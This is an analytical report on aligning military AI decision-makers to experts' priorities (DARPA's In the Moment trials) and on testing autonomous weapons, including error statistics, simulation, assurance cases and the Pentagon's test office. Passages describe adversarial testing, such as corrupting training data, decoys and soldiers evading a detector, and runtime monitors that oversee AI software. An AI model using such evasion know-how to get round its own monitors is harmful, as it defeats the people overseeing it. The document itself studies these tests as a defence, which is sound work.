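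SoarTech's actual calculations fit smooth curves to graded answers, so its scores would differ from those in the table. When the team represented each person by a single number, scores bunched between 0.3 and 0.5, even for decisions that the researchers had designed to match perfectly. Representing each person by a whole distribution spread the scores out. Cohn and colleagues estimate that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario, which is a lot to ask of a busy surgeon. Their own trials used far fewer.

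### What the experiments found

DARPA's main test was whether triage professionals would delegate. They would see decisions without knowing who or what had made them, then choose which decision-maker to trust with the next ones. By the end of the first phase, DARPA wanted them to choose aligned software 60% of the time over a baseline version that had no information about the attributes. Chance would give 50%. For the second phase, the call's table sets a target of 85%, though its text gives 80%.

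SoarTech's early results were mixed. A first study with ten people suggested that their answers fell into distinct styles. A second study, of 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics, found no significant link between alignment and trust for either attribute. The team concluded that it had used too few probes, about 12 per attribute, and that the scenarios were unclear. For the next study, it added estimates of how badly each casualty was hurt and showed participants the options the software had rejected. Alignment then predicted trust and delegation for volume of life but not for quality of life.

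The researchers then re-scored the same answers, using patterns from a separate group of people to calibrate each probe. With the new scores, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. The new method may well be better, but they devised it after seeing the weaker result, so it needs a test on fresh data.

DARPA gave the evaluation to a separate company, CACI, whose team has reported a larger effect. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of undated slides, present results from 64 military medical personnel, most of them probably combat medics, who made up 52 of the 75 people recruited. The experiment measured four attributes:

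- merit focus, or giving priority according to patients' moral responsibility for what happened
- affiliation focus, or giving priority to people close to one's own unit
- personal safety, or protecting oneself when treating patients is dangerous
- search or stay, or looking for more casualties instead of treating the ones already found

The researchers measured each participant's own profile, then showed them decisions made by software steered to a very similar profile, software steered to a very different one, and unsteered baseline software. Trust rose with alignment, with a correlation of 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once. When forced to choose between the aligned and baseline software, participants chose the aligned version 85% of the time. This equals DARPA's target for the second phase, though it is unclear from the slides which phase, if either, the experiment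 belonged to.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. A correlation of 0.22 means that the alignment score accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings, but a forced choice can turn a slight, consistent preference into a large majority. Participants also could not choose to trust neither decision-maker, so the 85% does not show how many medics would hand over a real patient. DARPA had set targets of 0.3 and then 0.5 for agreement between the alignment score and people's trust ratings. The slides report a different statistic, so the 0.22 cannot be compared directly with those targets, but it suggests that the score predicts trust only weakly.

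In a pilot study with similar results, *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) recruited 263 civilians with no medical training, mostly through Reddit. Each participant saw a fictional decision-maker that made either the same choice as they had in a similar case or the opposite one. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the choices matched. But some survey questions were about whether the decision-maker's approach was like the participant's own, which would produce some of this link by itself.

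Smith and colleagues also conclude that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the decision, but their regression does not support this. The interaction between explanation and agreement was not significant, and the estimated effect of explanations was smaller for people who agreed.

Kitware, which built some of the software, reports in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that its first-phase systems beat the baselines and earned higher trust, but gives no percentage for delegation. Britain has also taken part in trials. According to UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions*, medics learned only after the exercise that they had been dealing with AI, and researchers were still analysing the results.

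### Steering a language model

Most of the published software uses large language models. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) provides triage scenarios for testing them, each with a background, a question and several answers. Labels mark each answer as showing a high or low level of an attribute such as risk aversion. Researchers can therefore check whether a model steered towards high risk aversion picks a matching answer, but the labels don't show which answer is best for the patients.

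The simplest way to steer a model is to describe the profile in its instructions. *DecisionFlow* (2025) describes high and low settings for six attributes. The high setting for continuing care, for example, gives priority to patients whom the medic is already treating. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and the person who tried to stop the theft are both hurt, the thief more seriously. An unsteered model treats the thief first because of the injuries. When instructed to give great weight to moral desert (what people deserve), it treats the other person first and cites that person's "moral merit".

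In Kitware's later method, the language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a separate calculation picks the option nearest the target. Suppose the target for moral desert is 0.9, and the model rates treating the thief first at 0.1 and treating the other person first at 0.8. The distances from the target are 0.8 and 0.1, so the software chooses to treat the other person first. If the target were 0.2, the distances would be 0.1 and 0.6, and it would choose the thief.

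An engineer can inspect the ratings, and a hospital with a new commander can change the target without retraining the model. Kitware also gives the model a few worked examples from the relevant field to make its ratings more accurate. The choice still depends on those ratings, so if the model mistakes a reckless option for the cautious one, the arithmetic will select the reckless option.

Steering software toward a target seems to work. McVay and colleagues found that aligned software matched its target better than the baseline did on all four attributes, and the difference held for models from more than one developer.

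### The second phase

The second phase began in April 2025. DARPA had planned to spend it on triage after mass-casualty events, but the programme has moved into cybersecurity. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the new problem as balancing the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, which mean keeping it secret, accurate and accessible. A defender who finds an intruder in a hospital's network might disconnect the server that holds patient records. This protects the records but leaves doctors without them, and experienced defenders could disagree about whether to do it.

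Kitware is testing software agents in simulated networks. Some learn by trial and error, and others use language models. Different attributes can favour different actions, so the company has added a step that predicts which attributes matter for a given decision.

It is still unclear which attributes are worth copying. In *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), written for companies bidding on related research, DARPA said that no standard set exists and that "we need to understand what to align to". It wanted attributes that carry over between fields and predict trust. A profile built for medical triage may be of little use for managing a computer network, since a medic's views on whether some patients deserve care more than others don't indicate when to disconnect a server.

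The original schedule gave the second phase 18 months, until around October 2026. No results from the cybersecurity work appear to have come out by early December. DARPA's current programme page, *In the Moment*, lists none and now describes the aim as aligning "super intelligence" to individual people.

### Resemblance and correctness

DARPA bases its case for matching on the fact that any automated decision-maker already has somebody's priorities built in. The developers of a self-driving car, for example, choose how much risk it takes, and its owner cannot see or change that choice. Armed forces need to adjust such priorities as orders change. A profile lets an officer see the software's priorities and reject it if they are unacceptable. This is an advantage whether or not the score predicts trust.

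But experts can disagree about a question that has a right answer. Two surgeons may differ because one is worse at predicting who will survive, and hospital records could show which one. If they agree on each patient's chances but differ over whether to favour the young, records can't resolve the disagreement. Matching suits only this second kind of disagreement. SoarTech added injury estimates to its scenarios, which helps to separate the two kinds because everyone works from the same prognosis.

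Under the First Geneva Convention of 1949, only urgent medical reasons may decide the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. Software that closely matched a medic with a strong affiliation focus could earn a high alignment score by treating its own side first, in breach of that rule. An army might measure this tendency in order to exclude it rather than copy it, but matching an unlawful preference still raises the score as much as matching any other.

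Cohn and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger. Software matched to someone who cares strongly about quality of life might put severely disabled patients last, and would repeat that bias with every casualty. They say profiles should complement medical doctrine without overriding it. DARPA likewise says the attributes concern what shapes a decision beyond competence and expertise. On this view, doctrine first rules out the unacceptable options, and the software then uses the profile to choose among the rest.

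That is a sensible design, but most of the protection then comes from the doctrine, which someone has to write in a form that software can apply. Wood and Rebera's doubt that rules can capture good judgement applies here too. The published trials also did not test whether steered software stays within such limits when its profile would lead it to cross them.

Making a machine copy a person also gives up some of what the machine could add. Amin, Yin and Khanna describe a trade-off between two kinds of AI adviser. An adviser that is strong where people are weak can improve the joint result, but it may perform worse where people are strong. People may then lose trust in it and ignore it when they need it most. An adviser that resembles its user keeps the user's trust but may reinforce the user's mistakes.

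### Who chooses the person

In DARPA's plan, the evaluation team supplies the trusted experts, drawn from people who already make critical decisions. For the field hospital, the machine's choices should match the commander's, because the commander is responsible. Both approaches choose people based on their position in the organisation. Neither gives patients a say, and DARPA's call sets no procedure for checking whether the armed forces would endorse an expert's priorities in writing.

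Matching the machine to the largest cluster of experts is another decision. If three out of five experts favour one approach, their view becomes the standard and the views of the other two are discarded, although DARPA started from the premise that neither side is wrong. With so few experts, replacing one could reverse the result across a whole army.

The experiments also raise a problem for DARPA's first example, the soldier with little training. McVay and colleagues compared the software with the participant who would delegate to it, so they measured whether people trust software that resembles them. The inexperienced soldier, however, is supposed to rely on software that resembles an expert. If people trust software more when it resembles them, that soldier may reject the expert's priorities where they differ from his own.

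An armed force that adopted the method would do better to have someone outside the unit choose which people the software is matched to, and to record the reasons. It would also have to repeat the process when a commander left, or the software would keep applying the priorities of someone no longer responsible for the results.

### Willingness to delegate and justified trust

Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. This definition is useful because researchers can observe delegation, but automation bias can also lead people to delegate to machines that do not deserve their trust. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that a well-aligned system should sometimes counter this tendency, which appears even in grave decisions. Software designed to encourage delegation could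 make the problem worse.

A triage program could share a medic's priorities exactly but misread blood pressure in one patient out of ten. The medic might delegate to it because its reasoning resembles their own, and the alignment score would not reveal the fault. A useful experiment would plant such errors and measure whether medics catch fewer of them when the software reasons as they do, but the published studies do not report one.

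The blinding also makes the result harder to apply to real use, where people will know they are delegating to software. Hiding the source of each decision prevents prejudice for or against machines from affecting the result, which is right for testing whether similarity matters. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans for life-and-death decisions and another in which people were readier to delegate to AI, so the effect of knowing the source is hard to predict.

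McVay and de Visser (2025) write in *Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems* that researchers must test whether aligned systems are actually better as well as more trusted. It is difficult to say what "better" means without an answer key, but evaluators can measure part of it by checking whether the software reads injuries correctly, stays within doctrine and makes the same choice when irrelevant details change.

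*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person deciding whether to trust a machine weighs how far its values differ from their own against how accurate its beliefs are and what actions it can take. Trusting a machine with every problem would require almost perfect alignment, but it can make sense to trust a less aligned machine with one kind of problem.

In a hypothetical example, a tired medic misjudges who is in most danger in 20 of 100 cases. A program does so in only 5, but in another 10 it makes a choice the medic would reject on principle. If both kinds of failure are equally bad, the program is the better choice, with 15 failures against 20. If a clash of principle is twice as bad as a misjudgement, the program's weighted total rises to 25 and the medic should keep making the decisions. An alignment score measures only the 10 clashes of principle,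 so it cannot by itself show which is the better choice.

### From triage to the use of force

Cohn and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to rules of engagement, because decisions to fire also involve time pressure, uncertainty and conflicting values. If a commander would attack a vehicle only when at least 95% sure that it is armour, engineers could set mode B of the example system to the same threshold. That seems better than a threshold chosen by a programmer who will never see the battlefield.

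Matching the software's choices to a trusted commander's would not help the medics at the damaged tank, because even a perfect copy of the commander's caution cannot protect people whom the software does not recognise. Much of the danger with a drone lies in recognition, but DARPA's In the Moment programme deliberately left that problem out to keep the research on decision-making. DARPA gave the software a computer-readable description of each scene, so the algorithms did not have to recognise a wound or a vehicle.

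Triage differs from targeting in other ways too. Every option in a triage scenario helps someone, and delay can kill, whereas a drone hunting tanks can usually hold fire. An enemy who learned a drone's profile could exploit it with decoys, while casualties do not disguise themselves to exploit a medic's preferences. The law also has firmer answers about targets than about most triage, and it prohibits an attack on a civilian bus whatever profile the drone was matched to.

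People might also mistake a high score for human judgement. The score might support a prediction that the commander would have approved an attack, but that prediction is based on answers to probes given weeks earlier, and the commander has not considered this particular vehicle on this road. Under the American standard, a matched profile could be part of the evidence that a commander understands what the drone will do, but someone still has to judge whether to launch it.

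### ASIMOV and ethical difficulty

Another DARPA programme, Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV), does deal with weapons, though it is not building them or the algorithms that control them. It aims to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and whether an autonomous system is ready for it. DARPA's *ASIMOV* defines military operational values as the principles and standards that guide military personnel during operations, with adherence to the commander's intent as a key part.

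The contractors are developing software that generates many variations of a scenario with increasing ethical difficulty. For the example system, the series might begin with a lone tank on an empty plain, then add a farm, then a crew that may be surrendering, then medics. Testers could record the point at which the drone's behaviour stops being acceptable. In *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, Keller compares the intended framework to technology readiness levels, the scale engineers use to describe how mature an invention is.

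Such a scale would give approving officials a common vocabulary, which they now lack. It would still need an answer key, because someone must decide what counts as acceptable behaviour at each level. How difficult people find a case may also be a poor guide to how difficult it is for a machine. Most soldiers would find the case of the medics easy, but the example system would fail it.

DARPA issued the call for proposals in January 2024. According to DARPA (2024), it had awarded seven contracts by December to organisations including Lockheed Martin, the University of New South Wales and Kitware, which also works on In the Moment. One contract, with the American firm CoVar, was worth $8 million. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don’t know if what we’re trying to do is even possible."

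Keller describes ASIMOV as a 24-month programme in two phases. If work began when DARPA awarded the contracts in late 2024, the programme should be ending about now. DARPA promised to do the work in public and let anyone test the resulting tools. Its programme page still lists aims but no benchmark, tools or results, and it is unclear whether the second phase went ahead.

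## Testing the machine

An army that wants mode B approved has to show how often the drone would attack the wrong thing, using the tests available now rather than waiting for a scale of ethical difficulty. Directive 3000.09 requires tests but sets no pass mark. Engineers traditionally tested a weapon across its whole specification. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says this is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict and can change with a small change in the input, and developers revise the software so quickly that test results may apply only to a version no longer in use. Testers instead collect partial evidence in stages.

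### Conditions of use and component tests

Testers begin by writing down where, when and against what the weapon has to work. For the example system, this might be open farmland in summer daylight, against six types of armoured vehicle, while the enemy jams satellite navigation. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that requirements for autonomous systems are often too broad, too narrow or impossible to test. "Recognises armour in all conditions" is impossible to test because nobody can list all conditions. A narrower list can be tested, but it omits anything nobody thought of, so it will leave out the medics if the army thinks only about vehicles.

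The testers also have to define what counts as an error. A missed tank and an attack on a combine harvester are different failures, so each needs its own limit. The testers must then decide whether to measure errors per object or per flight. If a drone passes 1,000 harmless objects on every flight and attacks one in 1,000 of them, it makes one wrongful attack per flight on average.

After that, testers examine the components, above all the recognition software. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), from the office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), sets out a procedure. Developers train the software on one set of pictures, adjust it with a second and measure its performance with a third. Testers keep a fourth set hidden from the developers, who could otherwise tune the software to it. This set shares no pictures with the others and includes conditions absent from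 the training data.

A good score on the withheld pictures shows that the software can label new scenes, but not that the drone works. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of a component may not correlate directly with performance in operations. Retraining that helps the software find tanks under trees raises its score, but may not improve results in the field because the drone cannot dive through branches.

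Engineers can sometimes prove properties of simpler software mathematically. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) give the example of a proof that a weapon will not fire unless it has classified the target as hostile with more than 99% confidence. Such a proof covers every possible input, which no number of trials can do. But it does not show that the classification is correct, so a drone that mistakes a harvester for a tank with 99.5% confidence could attack it without breaking the rule.

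### Simulation

In a simulator, testers can fly the drone thousands of times and include events that are too rare or dangerous to stage, such as an ambulance arriving seconds before impact. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) accepts that testing every combat scenario live is not feasible, and calls for continuously checking simulations against physical tests.

Even in a simulator, testers cannot try every combination of conditions. Ten conditions, such as light, rain and altitude, with three settings each give 59,049 combinations. Combinatorial testing, one of the methods listed in the manual, reduces the work by covering interactions between a few conditions at a time. A well-chosen set of fewer than 20 flights can include every pair of settings, so it should expose a fault that always appears when rain coincides with a low sun, but it may miss a fault that also requires a particular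 altitude.

A simulator contains only what its programmers put in. Simulated tanks may have cleaner outlines than real ones, or always stand on the same kind of grass, and the software may do well by relying on cues that are missing in a real field. Testers can check for this by rebuilding some live flights in the simulator and comparing the errors. If the drone confuses harvesters with tanks in the field but never in the simulator, thousands of error-free simulated flights are poor evidence about the real error rate.

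### Trials with troops and an opponent

Live trials are either developmental or operational. According to the Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, developmental tests check whether a system meets its design requirements, while operational tests check whether it meets its operational intent. Engineers might first fly the example system over parked vehicles on a range and measure how often it picks the right one. Later, ordinary soldiers would use it on a realistic mission, with civilian traffic in the area and an opposing force trying to defeat it.

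The opposing force in a test has to be free to improvise. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how engineers spent six days with US Marines, teaching a robot's software to detect people. Eight Marines then tried to reach the robot undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted the whole way, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The software had learned to detect people walking, so another six days of watching Marines walk would not have revealed the problem.

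The manual also tells testers to attack the software, for example by corrupting its training data or deceiving the finished program. Such trials are expensive, so an army can afford only a few. They are better for finding faults than for measuring how often those faults will occur.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose officials want 95% confidence that the drone would attack fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the harmless vehicles it sees. Consider a drone that only just misses this standard, with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000. It handles one vehicle correctly with a probability of 0.999, and n vehicles in a row with a probability of 0.999ⁿ. The testers need enough vehicles that such a drone would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

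0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for a small error rate p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The number of trials is therefore close to 3 ÷ p, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

| Independent trials without an error | What they show with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 59 | Fewer than 1 error in 20 |
| 299 | Fewer than 1 in 100 |
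| 2,995 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| 29,956 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

A drone below the standard would fail the test at least 95% of the time, but this does not mean that a drone with a clean record has a 95% chance of being good enough. Even a drone with an error rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the maximum allowed, would fail about a quarter of the time by making at least one mistake in 2,995 trials.

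Testers who want to allow one error need about 4,740 trials, and they have to decide this before testing starts, because an army that restarts the count after every error will eventually get a run without errors from an unreliable drone.

The calculation also assumes independent trials, which are hard to get. A drone might see 100 vehicles on each of 30 flights, or 3,000 sightings in all, but the vehicles on one flight share the same weather, light and ground. Survey statisticians allow for such clusters by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of a cluster and r is the correlation between results within it. Even a correlation of 0.1 gives a divisor of 10.9, which reduces the 3,000 sightings to the equivalent of roughly 275 independent ones. As a rough guide, a test with no errors would then show that the error rate is below about 1 in 90.

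Armies can replay 3,000 recorded sightings through the drone's recognition software, then fly fewer live missions to check the rest of the drone, since few armies will stage 3,000 complete attacks.

Even 3,000 trials without an error give limited assurance against an enemy who adapts. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is an average over the vehicles a drone happens to meet, and an enemy who works out which kind of vehicle fools the drone can raise that rate by building more of them.

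### False alarms when targets are rare

A low error rate can still produce many wrong targets. Suppose the drone's camera passes over 1,000 objects, of which 20 are armoured vehicles. The software detects 95% of these vehicles and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other objects.

| | Armoured vehicles | Other objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the area | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Flagged as targets | 19 | about 20 | about 39 |
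| Not flagged | 1 | about 960 | about 961 |

About half the flagged objects are not targets. The error rate on harmless objects is small, but they outnumber targets 49 to 1.

The manual calls for three measures of software like this. Accuracy is the share of all objects that the software labels correctly, here about 98%. Recall is the share of real targets that it finds, here 95%. Precision is the share of flagged objects that really are targets, here only 49%. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy, but a program that never flags anything would be just as accurate, because it would label all 980 harmless objects correctly.

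Precision depends on how common armoured vehicles are in the area, as well as on the software. If 200 of the 1,000 objects were armoured vehicles, about 92% of the objects the same program flagged would be correctly identified, compared with about 9% if there were only two. A trial with 100 tanks and 100 lorries would give a precision of 98%, but that figure would not predict the program's precision in countryside full of farm machinery.

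In mode A, the operator would get 39 recommendations and, at three minutes each, spend nearly two hours reviewing them, about half of it on objects that are not targets. Separate tests would be needed to find out how operators react to so many false alarms. In mode B, the drone would attack the objects it had flagged until it ran out of munitions. To make 95% of the flagged objects real targets, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1% without missing more tanks. Confirming that rate of 1 in 1,000 takes the 3,000 clean trials.

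### Why results change in the field

Public measurements of military recognition software are rare, and the best-known ones are several years old. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that had worked on pictures of a single missile seen at an angle. On pictures from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while Maven's algorithms did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Neither account gives a false-alarm rate, so an official could not use either one to repeat the calculation above.

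In a civilian study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, following the original method as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing programs fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, although the researchers had not tried to make the pictures harder. The ranking of the programs barely changed, so the old test was still useful for choosing the best program, but not for predicting how often it would be wrong.

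Current software is much better than any of these programs. But a higher average does not reveal where a particular model fails, and war changes the conditions in several ways at once:

- **Terrain and weather.** Software trained mostly on desert may struggle in jungle, as Browne and Bailey point out, and a drone that has seen only summer fields has no experience of snow.
- **Decoys and disguises.** Crews in Ukraine have welded cages and sheet-metal sheds over their tanks, which changes the outline that recognition software relies on. A cheap wooden tank does the reverse and attracts attacks.
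- **Jamming.** Besides confusing the drone's navigation, jamming can degrade the picture that an operator sees.
- **Stale data.** A library of vehicle pictures describes the enemy's equipment on the day someone took them. Maps of hospitals and shelters go out of date in the same way.
- **Software changes.** Developers often compress a model so that it fits on a small onboard computer. The manual requires testers to consider the effect, because the compressed version may make mistakes that the original did not.

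These effects grow when targets are rare. If snow cut the example system's detection rate from 95% to 60% and raised its false alarm rate from 2% to 6%, the system would flag 12 armoured vehicles and about 59 other objects among the same 1,000. Only about one in six flagged objects would be a target.

### Retesting after a change

A new version of the software is technically a new machine, so it needs a new test even if developers only repeated the old training. According to the manual, developers can train twice on the same data and get two different models.

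How much testing a modified weapon needs depends on what has changed. In its directive, the Department of Defense treats a weapon as moving between operating states, which for the drone might include searching, tracking and attacking. A new state needs its own tests, and a change to how the weapon moves between states may require another operational trial of the whole system. For example, if the drone used to fly home after losing a target and engineers now let it resume its search, they have added no new ability, but the drone may find a different vehicle and attack it.

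Computers can replay thousands of stored sightings overnight, so it is practical to check every update for old mistakes. Each replay is less useful than the last, because developers learn from every pass or failure and after enough rounds have in effect tuned the software to pictures they never saw. The manual therefore calls for the withheld set to grow. Live trials are much slower, so a unit that receives new software every two weeks will have to fly some versions that no opposing force has tried to fool.

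### Assurance cases

By this point, the approving officials have a stack of results that do not add up to a single number. An assurance case is a written argument that connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it, through smaller claims and stated assumptions. The autonomy guidebook recommends it. For mode B, the overall claim might be that the drone is acceptably safe to civilians on fifteen-minute flights over open farmland in summer. A short version could look like this:

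| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The software mistakes fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless vehicles for armour | 3,000 independent sightings without an error | All the recordings come from one region |
| The drone stays inside its search area | Proof of the boundary rule, flights under jamming | The navigation error is larger than the safety margin |
| It breaks off if it loses the chosen vehicle | Live trials with smoke and dust | It locks on to a similar vehicle and does not register the loss |
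| Commanders launch it only over suitable areas | Training records, standing orders | People arrive after the launch |

The last column is the most useful because it gives a sceptical official somewhere to start. The format also exposes gaps: for example, no row deals with medics beside a real tank, since the first claim covers only harmless vehicles.

An assurance case can also end up recording only what everyone already believes. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft type with thirty years of service was safe anyway. Someone outside the programme should therefore have the job of looking for flaws in the argument, with enough time and data to do it.

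### Monitoring in operation

Some protection has to work during the flight. Runtime assurance, which both guidebooks cover, uses a simple program to monitor a complicated one and take over when the complicated one crosses a limit. Engineers can test the simple program thoroughly because it does so little. On the example system, it could enforce the limits on time and area, but it cannot distinguish a harvester from a tank. A second recognition program that uses heat instead of visible light might catch some of those mistakes, though a heated decoy could fool both recognition programs.

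Other problems become visible only over weeks. The manual requires testers to support both the timely detection of data drift (a change in what the software encounters) and ways of returning to an earlier version or a safer mode. In the example, snow raises the number of flagged objects from about 39 per 1,000 to about 71. A unit could notice this rise without knowing which flags were wrong. More enemy tanks would also raise the count, so someone has to check a sample. Twenty flagged objects would probably be enough, since about ten should be tanks in summer and only three or four in snow.

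### Readiness levels

Officials who buy weapons often summarise progress with technology readiness levels, which run from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the system has worked successfully in real operations. The scale suits hardware, which tends to fail in predictable and repeatable ways. Browne and Bailey argue that it misses much of the risk in AI. A drone can reach level 7 after a prototype works in an operational environment, and still fail the first time it snows.

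They propose five further criteria, each a gate that a system should pass before full deployment:

- **Alignment:** the system keeps to the commander's goals, the law and the rules of engagement. This is a wider idea than DARPA's alignment score.
- **Justified confidence:** test results, including results under stress, support the trust that people place in the system.
- **Governance:** someone is responsible for monitoring the system, recording its versions and shutting it down.
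- **Data readiness:** the training and test data match the conditions of use.
- **Human readiness:** operators and commanders have trained with the system and know its limits.

Separate gates prevent a strong result in one area from hiding a weak one in another. If the example system had excellent hardware and well-trained crews but failed on data readiness for winter, an official would know to forbid winter flights or request more pictures. A single score might hide that failure by averaging it with the stronger results.

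But the proposal contains no pass marks, so two assessors could easily disagree about whether the drone's governance is good enough. Browne and Bailey also do not try the proposal on a real system. They say in the abstract that they will demonstrate that it is feasible, but the paper mostly lists tools that could help. They also accept that an urgent need may justify deploying a system that only partly meets a criterion, as long as the shortfall is recorded. The criteria would be more useful if each came with a number or a test, such as a maximum false-alarm rate for every season in which the army wants to fly the drone.

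### The Pentagon's test office

Browne and Bailey would ideally give the assessment to an independent team. For major American weapons, DOT&E does that job. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which jammed in Vietnam. The armed services run their own trials, but DOT&E approves the test plans for the programmes on its oversight list, evaluates the results, and reports to the secretary of defense and Congress.

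DOT&E's 2024 manual covers AI-enabled systems as well as autonomous ones, so it could apply to the headquarters program that ranks 300 vehicles if the Pentagon bought the program through its normal acquisition system. The 2025 autonomy guidebook, from a separate office, excludes decision aids that do not physically act. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until test procedures mature, so it would not cover a targeting assistant built on a large language model. DOT&E said in March 2026 that it would overhaul its policies and manuals, so the rules may change soon.

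The office has fewer people to apply them. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. A defence official told DefenseScoop that it had previously had 82 civilians and 12 military staff. Congress's auditors at the GAO count authorised posts instead of people, and the figures in their *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 civilian posts before the order, 30 just after it and 45 by January 2026. The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. By these figures, there were about three programmes for each civilian post before the cut, nearly six just after it and just under four in early 2026.

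Hegseth argued that the office duplicated other work and slowed the delivery of weapons. He said the cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the cuts might lower the quality of second opinions without making weapons less safe. That is plausible for familiar hardware, since the services still carry out the tests.

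GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff, who have an interest in a larger office, told the auditors that they had more programmes than before, some in unfamiliar fields, and that the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls had grown. A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. GAO did not identify a weapon that failed because of the cuts, but this is weak evidence in favour of the cuts because nobody can count undocumented faults.

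Head count understates how much the loss of expertise matters for AI, because checking whether 3,000 sightings are independent, or whether a simulator makes the software look better than it is, takes someone who knows the subject. Programmes on the Pentagon's faster acquisition routes also get less outside scrutiny. In a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of Congress note that only 15 of about 110 programmes on one such route were on the oversight list in February 2026. If the army bought the example system that way, the directive would still require tests, but the army might be the only body judging them.

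The letter says that the Pentagon had given no analysis to justify the cuts as of May 2026. It also argues that the Pentagon is not complying with a fiscal year 2026 law that requires the secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job.

DOT&E's published findings are useful when they are specific. *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes one from the latest annual report, about a very large bunker-busting bomb called the GBU-57. American aircraft dropped 14 of them on Iran in June 2025. DOT&E reported that they guided accurately and worked as intended, then removed the bomb from its oversight list. By the same arithmetic as for the drone, 14 successes alone show only that the failure rate is below about 19%, so the decision to end oversight makes sense only alongside earlier tests. People also choose the GBU-57's target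 point beforehand, whereas a drone in mode B would choose among different objects each time, so 14 good attacks by the drone would be much weaker evidence about the fifteenth.

Such findings are now harder for outsiders to find. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture", as quoted in the Project On Government Oversight's *POGO Preserves Hidden DOT&E Operational Testing Documents*. The reports were unclassified and people had been downloading them for years, though an enemy could learn something from a list of weaknesses. In mid-August the files were still on the site for anyone who knew the addresses. The watchdog group has posted its own links to the files and argues that the removal appears to break laws requiring public reports. Senator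 Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have demanded an explanation, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

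## Testing the operator together with the machine

Testers have to test the operator and the software together because they can't work out the pair's error rate from separate tests. Suppose the example system's software raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless objects, and an operator working alone mistakes 10% of them for armour. If their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would attack only 0.2% of harmless objects. But a combine harvester half hidden by trees is hard for both to identify, and an operator who sees the label "armoured vehicle" may look less carefully than one who sees only the picture.

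The official inquiries support only part of what is usually said about two American disasters, the standard examples of a capable machine and a trained crew failing together. Writers cite the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as a case of automation bias, and the USS *Vincennes* as a case of the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it.

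### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. They also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the Defense Science Board (2005) judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. The batteries operated largely automatically, and the army trained operators to trust the software. This approach makes sense under heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged.

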